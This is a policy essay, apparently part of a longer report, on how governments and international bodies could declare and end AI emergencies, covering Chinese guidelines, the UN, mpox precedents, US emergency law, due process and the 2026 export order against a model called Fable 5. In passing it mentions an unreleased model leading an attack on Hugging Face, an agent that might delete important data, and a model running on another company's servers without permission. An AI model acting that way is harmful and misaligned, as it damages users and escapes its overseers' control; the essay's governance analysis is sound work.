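China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's emergency law divides the response to any disaster into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied those four phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

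The guidelines aren't binding, and they mostly concern what companies should do. Zhang and colleagues don't identify an official who would declare an AI emergency at each level. For other disasters in China, responsibility generally rises from county governments to the central government as the event gets worse. That works for a flood because it starts in a particular place. But people use a chatbot all over the country, so no county has an obvious claim to decide about it, and the central government would probably have to take charge of even small AI emergencies.

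Chinese regulators, unlike American ones, require a company to register a generative AI model that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. As with pesticides, registration gives officials leverage and some earlier test results, although the assessments mainly cover content, such as whether the model's output upholds "core socialist values".

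Zhang and colleagues want registration to cover catastrophic risks too. Each frontier developer would have to write a safety policy listing several dangerous abilities its models don't yet have and what it will do if a model acquires them. For example, the developer might promise to suspend public access to a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It would regularly test its models for these abilities. If an emergency happened anyway, the developer would restrict the model, cloud computing companies could cut off its hardware, and outside experts vetted in advance might help patch it.

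The paper focuses more on preventing emergencies than on declaring them, and compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Deciding in advance what will happen at each threshold would avoid a lot of argument during a crisis. But the developer would still run many of the tests, and it loses money if it admits that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises on AI safety. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and by December 2025 eight of them hadn't, including all three Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the policies to be mandatory.

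In early 2026 the Chinese government responded quickly to a smaller problem. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread through technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. An order to its developer would not have affected copies people had already downloaded, but the government could order the organizations it controlled to restrict their use. Other governments could also restrict a dangerous open-weight model, at least in their own offices and public hospitals.

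### What the United Nations could declare

A WHO-style system for AI would let an international official declare an AI emergency of international concern. The official would decide after receiving advice from experts, and governments would receive non-binding recommendations. The United Nations is the obvious place for this system, but it currently has no such official or procedure.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, was not designed as an Emergency Committee and has no mandate to declare an emergency. Its 40 members summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in one report a year, which should inform governments without telling them what to do. The panel deals only with civilian AI. A yearly report is also too slow for responding to a newly discovered jailbreak.

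The UN Security Council could in theory order countries to shut down an AI system, because its resolutions can bind every member state. The United States and China can both veto such a resolution, and most frontier developers are in one of those two countries. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues don't expect either country to accept binding limits soon (*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Chatham House). They think the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, and that China won't let outsiders inspect confidential model weights.

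They argue that governments may cooperate only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl and on banking after 2008. The sensible course is then to prepare what they will need beforehand:

- Governments would agree on "red lines", meaning types and levels of AI risk that they all consider unacceptable, and draft treaties that they could sign quickly when the mood changed.
- National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would get a formal role in responding to crises, with the money to do it. At present they mostly do research and testing.
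- Each government would give itself emergency powers that start automatically when set conditions are met. It could demand data and temporarily restrict a system, subject to courts and transparency rules.
- Allied institutes would form joint teams of experts who could help diagnose an emergency in another country.

The draft treaties have an encouraging precedent. American officials had a complete text for gradually reducing the use of gases called HFCs years before other countries were willing to adopt it in 2016. Giving the institutes a formal role also makes sense, because they already have agreements with developers and contacts with one another.

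The automatic triggers are harder to defend. They would stop a timid minister from waiting too long, but somebody still has to decide whether the conditions are met, and experts don't yet agree on which abilities or warning signs matter most. A trigger could work for an easily checked fact, such as a model running on another company's servers without permission, but would work badly for a judgement such as whether a jailbreak gives criminals a serious advantage.

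Wilkinson and colleagues also explain why some crises lead to cooperation and others don't. Governments cooperated after 2008 because the major powers had all suffered, agreed on what had gone wrong, and already had central banks and regulators to act on it. During Covid-19, governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame. An AI emergency could easily resemble Covid-19. If an American model attacked Chinese hospitals, or a Chinese model attacked American ones, officials would have to rule out a deliberate attack before anyone could discuss a common response. They suggest joint investigations and direct lines between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. These seem useful even if no treaty follows.

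The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The list doesn't include emergency declarations, but the Compact could still supply a necessary part of a system for making them, because an international body that declares emergencies would need prompt disclosure of incidents more than almost anything else. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes any agreement there harder to reach but more useful.

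### Two alarms over mpox in 2024

Two international bodies separately declared the mpox outbreak of 2024 an emergency. A new form of the virus had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to several neighbouring countries that summer. On 13 August the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a public health emergency of continental security for the first time. WHO declared a global emergency the next day.

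WHO would probably have reached the same decision at about the same time without the African agency's declaration, because it had announced a week earlier that it would convene its Emergency Committee. The continental declaration may have made it harder for WHO's experts to say no, as three earlier committees did over Ebola in 2018 and 2019, but one case isn't enough to tell whether it did.

The overlap doesn't seem to have caused much confusion. Three weeks later the two bodies published a joint response plan with a single budget of nearly $600 million. The first vaccines from abroad reached the Congo in September, and vaccination began in October. The long wait suggests that a lack of supplies and approvals was a bigger obstacle than a lack of declarations.

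WHO ended its mpox emergency on 5 September 2025, a day after Africa CDC decided to keep its continental emergency in place. Both decisions could be right, because a disease can stop being a global emergency while it is still one for Africa. But a donor or health minister who wanted to stop paying could cite WHO's decision.

Overlap did little harm here because neither declaration required anyone to act. When two bodies can issue warnings, they mostly repeat each other, and if one hesitates, the other can still warn people. Overlapping powers to give orders are riskier. If the United States and the EU could each shut a model down everywhere, a mistake by either would cut off every user, but if both had to agree, each could wait for the other. The EU avoids these problems by restricting a model only on its own market, though a large developer might find it simpler to withdraw the model everywhere.

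### The case for an international declarer

A hosted model serves users in many countries from a few data centres, so a dangerous model can harm people whose governments have no authority over its developer. A needless shutdown can harm them too. The June 2026 order cut off users around the world who had no vote in the United States and no part in the process. Officials who answer only to Americans have little reason to consider losses at a hospital in Lyon, so they will tend to underestimate the harm from a false alarm. They may also underestimate the harm from missing a real hazard if most of the victims are abroad.

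An international official could take everyone's losses into account, but could not have restored Fable 5 or taken it offline against the US government's wishes. WHO likewise cannot make countries follow its recommendations, and the United States has left the organization. Governments also regard frontier AI as a source of military and economic power, so they are less likely to obey an outside body about it than about a virus.

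A smaller reform would help foreign users sooner. Before the AI Office restricts a system in an EU country, it must notify that country's authority. American law could similarly require officials to notify allied governments before an order takes effect, or within a day afterward if there is no time. The allies couldn't block the order, but they could say which hospitals needed an exception and start moving people to another model.

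### An alarm without orders

The most promising international body is probably one that can raise an alarm but can't give orders. It would assess reports about dangerous models, publish a finding, recommend measures, and leave national officials to decide what to do. An American or Chinese government might tolerate the body's findings even if it would never accept a foreign shutdown order.

An international body that declared AI emergencies could test many AI systems without permission, a large advantage over WHO, which can't enter a country without it. Anyone can open an account with a popular chatbot, so the body's staff could test a reported jailbreak within hours. They could also run open-weight models on their own machines. But a developer could block their accounts, and to examine an unreleased model, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, they would need the developer's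 consent or the help of a national institute with legal access.

In the Friday case, the security firm could send its report to the body as well as to its own government. The body would give the developer and its home government 24 hours to reply, much as WHO does with an outbreak report, and would run its own tests in the meantime. If the jailbreak worked, the body would first warn hospitals and their governments in confidence. It would publish the details after a patch, or earlier if criminals clearly had them already. Its advice could differ by country, as WHO's did for Ebola in 2026. The developer's government might consider limiting access to the model, countries whose data centres ran it might look for signs of misuse, and other countries might only need to protect their networks.

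The finding would also be useful after a government had acted. In June 2026, the public had only two accounts of the jailbreak, the administration's and Anthropic's. If the British testers who had examined Fable 5 before its release, or an international team, had published an opinion on Amazon's report within a week, it would have been much harder to keep a mistaken order in place or to dismiss a justified one as retaliation.

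Even a warning can do damage if governments overreact. Suppose a warning about an AI model would avoid $2 billion in harm if the danger is real, and would cost hospitals $20 million in extra work whether or not it is. An international body should issue the warning if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. If some governments would respond by blocking the model, costing users in those countries another $200 million and protecting nobody further, the threshold rises to 11 per cent. WHO has had the same problem with travel bans and has never found a good answer. An AI body could at least state in each warning which measures it considers excessive, and publish a list of the governments that take them anyway.

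Wilkinson and colleagues think the network of AI safety institutes is the best host for joint emergency teams, and it would be a good host for this body too. According to Christoph, its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and they already work on shared methods for testing models. The network would need a rule that members can publish a finding without the consent of the developer's home country. Otherwise the United States could block findings on most of the models that matter.

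China isn't among the members Christoph names, and a warning from a group of American allies about a Chinese model would look political in Beijing. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could offer neutral places for negotiation. One of them might also host a laboratory where American and Chinese scientists repeat the network's tests. An open-weight Chinese model would be a good first choice because the scientists could examine it without asking for access.

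## Time limits, renewal and appeal

In the United States, the official who declares an emergency usually also decides when it is over, and has more reason to renew it than to end it. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model could do $20 billion in harm, and keeping it offline costs users about $0.5 billion a week. If the developer has patched the model and the chance that it is still dangerous has fallen to 2 per cent, another week offline would avoid at most $400 million in expected harm, so the official should lift the order. But if an attack followed, people would blame the official, whereas few would notice who had signed a renewal.

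### How long American emergencies last

The US health secretary declared a public health emergency over Covid-19 at the end of January 2020, and it lasted until 11 May 2023. Each declaration under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act runs for 90 days, so two secretaries had to renew it more than a dozen times. President Biden said in September 2022 that the pandemic was over, but his health secretary renewed the emergency the next month.

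There was a decent reason to keep the COVID-19 public health emergency in place. Congress had given states extra Medicaid money during the emergency on condition that they kept people enrolled, and millions of people could have lost their insurance if it had ended suddenly. In December 2022 Congress gave the enrollment rule its own end date, which made the emergency easier to end. An AI emergency order could become hard to end for similar reasons if, for example, hospitals received money or legal protection for as long as a model stayed offline.

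The opioid emergency has lasted even longer. An acting health secretary declared it in October 2017, and secretaries in three administrations have renewed it, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in March 2025. Opioids were still killing tens of thousands of Americans a year when Kennedy renewed it, but by then a power meant for sudden events had become permanent policy.

Presidents declare a different kind of emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Congress passed partly because old emergencies never seemed to end. Emergencies declared under the act lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency for more than 45 years because it gives them the legal power to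 freeze Iranian assets. More than 40 such emergencies are in force.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. After a 1983 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on such votes, Congress changed the Act to require the president's signature on the resolution. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency on the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed the resolution.

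A time limit does little if the person who declared the emergency can also renew it, and it hardly seems to matter then whether the limit is 90 days or a year.

The danger may be smaller for AI than this record suggests. Most of these declarations release money or support sanctions, so few voters want them to end. But millions of people would complain about losing a popular chatbot, and the June 2026 order lasted only 18 days even though it had no time limit. The orders most likely to linger are probably ones few people notice, such as a ban on one specialized use or on a model from a small developer without political allies in Washington.

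### What states changed after 2020

Governors used emergency powers heavily during Covid-19, and several states then restricted them.

In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters cut the length of a governor's disaster declaration from 90 days to 21, after which only the legislature can extend it. Legislators can also end one at any time without the governor's signature, as they did with the Covid-19 declaration that June. In August their leaders declined to extend an opioid declaration that Governor Tom Wolf had been renewing since January 2018, and it lapsed. The new limit doesn't seem to have hampered the response to a more sudden emergency. When part of a major highway in Philadelphia collapsed in June 2023, crews reopened it within two weeks.

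Kentucky's legislators limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless they approved an extension. Governor Andy Beshear sued and lost in the state's supreme court in August 2021, while infections were rising fast. He then had to call a special session, where legislators extended the emergency but cancelled his mask rule for schools. They had used their control over how long orders lasted to change what they required.

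Wisconsin had a 60-day limit on emergency declarations. Governor Tony Evers avoided it by declaring new emergencies over the same pandemic, until the state's supreme court ruled in March 2021 that he couldn't. An AI law would need a similar ban on repeat declarations, or an official could let an order expire and issue an identical one the next day.

Michigan's supreme court went further in October 2020 and struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor issue whatever "reasonable" orders seemed necessary to protect life and property. It held that the legislature had given away too much of its own power. Within days the state health department reimposed many of the same restrictions under a different law. Federal officials could similarly turn to export controls if Congress limited only a new AI emergency power.

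These cases are good evidence that taking renewal away from the governor shortens emergencies. They provide little evidence about whether people were better or worse off, because the states differed in too many other ways.

### Five ways to end an order

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Nobody has to take the blame for ending the order | It ends even if the danger hasn't |
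| Renewal by the same official | Fast, by someone who knows the case | The official has little reason to stop |
| Renewal only on fresh evidence | Makes officials keep testing | They may present something trivial as new |
| Approval by the legislature | Elected members share responsibility | Slow, partisan, and legislators may be away |
| Renewal by a different body | It has no earlier decision to defend | It needs staff who can act at short notice |

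The best arrangement for AI is probably the short order suggested earlier, which a secretary issues and only an independent agency can extend. The agency should also need fresh evidence for an extension, from a new test of the version the developer now wants to offer. Congress is badly placed to judge a jailbreak, but it could reasonably have to approve any order that lasted longer than, say, six months, because by then the restriction is a policy rather than an emergency measure.

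The developer should also be able to ask for the order to end early once it has a patch. Otherwise a model that became safe on the second day of a 30-day order might stay offline for another 28 days.

### Acting first and hearing the company later

Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government can't take away a person's or company's liberty or property without due process of law. That normally means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. With an emergency order, the government acts first and provides these afterward, which the Supreme Court allows under certain conditions.

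The leading case is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The law required federal inspectors to stop a coal mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. Mine owners complained that they got no hearing first, and pointed to orders that officials had later overturned. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that any emergency programme will involve some mistakes and that this one had fairly specific standards and quick ways to correct errors. An owner could ask the interior secretary for temporary relief, and the secretary had to answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials had held a hearing at or near the mine.

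Courts decide how much process a company is due by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh three things:

- how much the company stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the burden of providing that safeguard.

For an order against a leading AI model, the first two factors would weigh heavily for the developer, and the third would weigh heavily for the government if criminals already had the jailbreak. But sending the developer the evidence and listening to its answer for an hour would burden officials very little. Even in the Friday case, they would have trouble justifying an order if they hadn't done at least that.

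The later hearing has to be prompt, and how prompt depends on the case. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but not the procedure that followed, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official whom a grand jury had already indicted. An AI developer's position is closer to the trainer's, because no grand jury has looked at the evidence and a shutdown may be over in three weeks.

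Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced two recent rulings on the question. In one, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials should have heard the company before acting because they hadn't shown any urgency. A hearing might well have changed the result. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it can't do either once the Pentagon has installed the model. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions they were defending.

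The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the other designation. According to Bot Mutiny, it held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after designating it. The court also treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless, because the company had since made its case and lost. Hegseth had denied Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June, 91 days after the first notice. If a hearing on the June export order had taken as long, it would have ended in September.

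About five weeks earlier, the same court had been stricter in the case of Hesai, a laser sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled that officials must first show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless they have a "particularized" reason to wait. A general appeal to national security isn't enough. The court contrasted Hesai's case with an older one in which the government had seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away.

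A developer can't carry off a hosted model to escape an order, so telling it about the evidence a few hours early rarely makes the danger worse. The only good reason to skip this step is therefore lack of time. With open-weight models, however, news of a coming order might prompt thousands of people to download copies. In June, according to Anthropic, officials telephoned the company more than four hours before the letter arrived but gave no details. Sending Amazon's report at the time of that call would probably have done much to meet the standard in *Hesai*.

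Hesai sued in May 2024 and won in August 2026, but the court left it on the list while the Pentagon redid the process. Similarly, an AI developer could prove that officials had denied it a hearing and still not get its model back.

### Legion's suit and the tariff ruling

The June order ended before it was tested in court. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology start-up with staff in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was integral to its platform, according to *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026). *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Legion asked the court to restore its access during the case to prevent its business from being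 destroyed.

When Commerce lifted the controls a week later, Legion got most of what it wanted, but no answer to its legal claims. The government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could fairly reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back, and that courts can still hear a case when the government is likely to repeat what it did. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit still heard the case partly for that reason, although the Pentagon had replaced the disputed listing with a new one.

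Export law makes such suits hard to win. Congress exempted Commerce's export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge a federal agency. According to a Lawfare article on the Pentagon dispute, a suit can survive such an exemption if it claims that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them.

Legion made the second kind of claim. According to Rasser, it argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Among other things, it argued that the main emergency sanctions law excludes informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording from Congress before they read a law as granting a power of great economic or political importance.

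In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used them to impose tariffs on most imports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law he relied on doesn't authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). Lower courts therefore have a clear holding about tariffs but no majority on when the doctrine applies to emergency powers.

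The government could answer Legion that restricting exports for national security, unlike taxing imports, is ordinary executive work, and that an order against two models is much smaller than a worldwide tariff. Legion could reply that the same reading of export law would let Commerce switch off any chatbot in the country. The narrower argument, that typing a question into Fable 5 doesn't "release" any technology, seems stronger because a judge could accept it without settling the doctrine's scope.

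Congress could still create an emergency power over AI. The doctrine mostly limits agencies that rely on vague statutes or ones written for other purposes, and both House bills would explicitly let a secretary restrict a model. But the bills also contain looser terms. If the homeland security secretary called a deleted log file a "covered incident" and shut down a model with 300 million users, a court might doubt that Congress had meant to allow it.

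The tariff case also shows how long a successful challenge can take. The ruling came more than ten months after Trump declared the trade emergency, and importers paid the tariffs in the meantime. In June 2026 customs officials were still testifying in a dispute over refunds, according to International Trade Insights (2026).

### The June order under other clocks

The table applies the deadlines in the main proposals to the June order, counting from Friday 12 June and assuming everyone uses all the time allowed. For Rasser's proposal, the 72-hour review starts that Friday and the order follows it. The last row uses the mining law from *Hodel*.

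| Procedure | First deadline | Next decision | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual order | None | None | None; Commerce lifted it on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 14 June, company's petition to the secretary | 19 June; silence means no | None |
| FRONTIER Act | 22 June, under the 10-day hearing rule | 22 July, decision after the hearing | 27 July |
| Atlantic Council | 14 June, CAISI's finding reaches Congress | 12 July, renewal on new evidence | 12 July |
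| Rasser | 15 June, end of the review | 15 July, written determination | 15 July, if there is no determination |
| Surface mining law | 17 June, answer to a request made on the first day | 12 July, last day for a hearing | 12 July, if there was no hearing |

Every automatic end date falls after 30 June, so none of these time limits would have shortened the shutdown. The Kill Switch Act gives the fastest answer to an objection, but the answer comes from the same secretary who issued the order. The CAISI finding in the Atlantic Council's plan and the 72-hour review in Rasser's might have changed the outcome, because officials would have had to meet those conditions beforehand.

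Courts would probably have acted too late. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in California on 9 March, and Judge Lin blocked the designation 17 days later, which is fast. At that speed, if Anthropic had sued over the export order on 12 June, the evening it arrived, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. A ruling in Legion's suit would have come on 10 July. The D.C. Circuit was slower, taking 28 days to refuse to suspend the Pentagon's designation and 200 days from the petition to decide the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At that pace, a suit filed on 12 June would have brought an interim ruling on 10 July and a final decision on 29 December.

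A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. But the judge would have had only a letter warning of foreign military intelligence, with no facts to check, and few judges would overrule the government on that basis over a weekend. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that companies in Anthropic's position might do better by negotiating than by suing. That is sensible advice, but a company whose model is offline during negotiations can't realistically refuse the government's terms, and without a lawsuit no court rules on whether the order was lawful.

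If the first order had been limited to seven days, it would have ended on 19 June unless someone outside Commerce had renewed it. A week is enough time for a laboratory to test one bypass on harder tasks, which would have settled most of the argument. If the result had been bad, the shutdown could have continued on better evidence.

### Who may appeal, and whether the model stays off

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the developer can appeal. It has 60 days to go to court, the same as under the supply-chain law that Anthropic used against the Pentagon, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic needed only five days. The more serious problem is that a developer may have reasons not to appeal, such as a pending contract or a wish to stay on good terms with the department, or may give up early, as the makers of dinoseb did.

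Customers like Legion should therefore have their own right to appeal. Without that right, they can try an ordinary lawsuit, but they must show that the order injured them and that a ruling would help. Legion could point to its lost access. The government could reply that Anthropic, not Commerce, had switched the model off for Americans, but Anthropic did so only because of the order. To keep thousands of customers from filing separate appeals, a law could let a few representatives speak for them, perhaps one for hospitals and one for companies that defend networks.

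Foreign users are in the weakest position. People with no presence or property in the United States generally can't claim due process there, so a hospital in Lyon would have to rely on an American customer with the same complaint, or on the French government. A law could at least let foreign users send written evidence of their losses.

Whether an appeal suspends the order matters more than who may bring it. If every appeal switched the model back on, a developer could defeat an emergency order just by appealing. The Kill Switch Act sensibly keeps the order in force while the secretary reconsiders it, though a court can still suspend it by granting a stay. In April the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic a stay in its Pentagon case. The order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judges consider whether the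 company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, and where the government's and the public's interests lie. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer such harm, but they ruled for the government because they were weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military operations during a conflict.

A shutdown of a public model would be harder for the government to defend, since the harm to hospitals and network defenders would count in the company's favor. A judge might also prefer a partial stay that restored access only for vetted users. This remedy would suit AI well, and a law could expressly invite courts to consider it.

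### Secret evidence

In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit followed earlier cases about groups that the State Department had listed as terrorist organizations. Officials could keep classified material from those groups but had to show them the rest. American judges can read secret evidence privately. This protects the government's sources, but no one argues against the evidence, and a judge who knows little about jailbreaks may not spot a weak claim. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the excluded party but generally can't discuss the secret material with that party after reading it.

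Much of the evidence about an AI model doesn't need to be secret from its developer. The public shouldn't see a working jailbreak, but the developer needs it to fix the problem. Officials would mainly need to withhold how they learned something. If they learned that a foreign group had gained access to a model, for example, they could tell the developer which accounts looked suspicious without revealing the source. A special advocate with a technical adviser could examine the withheld evidence. The law should also require some unclassified evidence for every order that lasts longer than a few days, because otherwise a secretary could keep a model offline on grounds that nobody outside the government had tested.

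Officials may also claim secrecy when they don't need it. In the California case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had cited a power to limit disclosure but then filed its entire record publicly.

### Who pays for a false alarm

At present the developer and its customers bear nearly all the cost of a mistaken order. The law on suing the federal government for damages excludes claims over officials' policy judgements and, separately, claims for losses from a quarantine. Businesses that closed under pandemic orders mostly lost when they claimed in court that the government had taken their property. The tariff refunds are a much easier case, because the government collected that money and can return it, whereas it never received the revenue that Legion lost.

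The lack of compensation can help a company get an order suspended. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's losses as irreparable because the company had no way to recover them. If a law promised full repayment, judges would have less reason to suspend a doubtful order.

Compensation would make officials consider what a shutdown costs, but it could make them too timid. Pesticide law once required the EPA to pay for stocks that people could no longer use, and critics complained that this discouraged the agency from suspending pesticides. In 1988 Congress ended most payments to manufacturers but kept them for farmers and other end users, paid from a general government fund.

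That seems a reasonable model for AI. Hospitals and other essential users would have had no part in creating the danger, so a general fund could pay their extra costs, such as hiring staff or switching to another model in a hurry. Compensating everyone in full for the 18-day false alarm in the earlier example might cost $1.3 billion, which legislators would be unlikely to promise. Developers could reasonably bear their own losses when officials had followed the rules, since they chose to release the model and are best placed to test it. The case for paying them would be much stronger if officials had issued the order without the required evidence.

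### When officials refuse to act

People harmed because the government failed to declare an emergency have even less recourse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts normally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, partly because agencies have limited staff and must choose their cases. The main exception is for laws that specify when the agency must act. The AI Kill Switch Act provides that the secretary "may" issue an order, and has no procedure for challenging a refusal.

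A 1970 case suggests a modest remedy for official delay. Petitioners had asked the agriculture secretary to suspend the pesticide DDT, and he had neither done so nor explained why not. The D.C. Circuit ruled that such a delay could amount to a refusal, and sent the matter back to him for a decision or an explanation.

An AI law could give a few parties, such as hospital associations, state governors and CAISI's own testers, the right to a written answer within 72 hours. If officials missed the deadline, a court could order them to answer but not to shut anything down. In the Friday case, a hospital association could file its request that evening and learn the government's decision and reasons by Monday, though the answer might have to stay confidential until the developer had fixed the jailbreak. But an official who has to sign a refusal may find it safer to sign an order. Letting the official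 answer with a milder measure, such as a private warning or an urgent test, would reduce that temptation.
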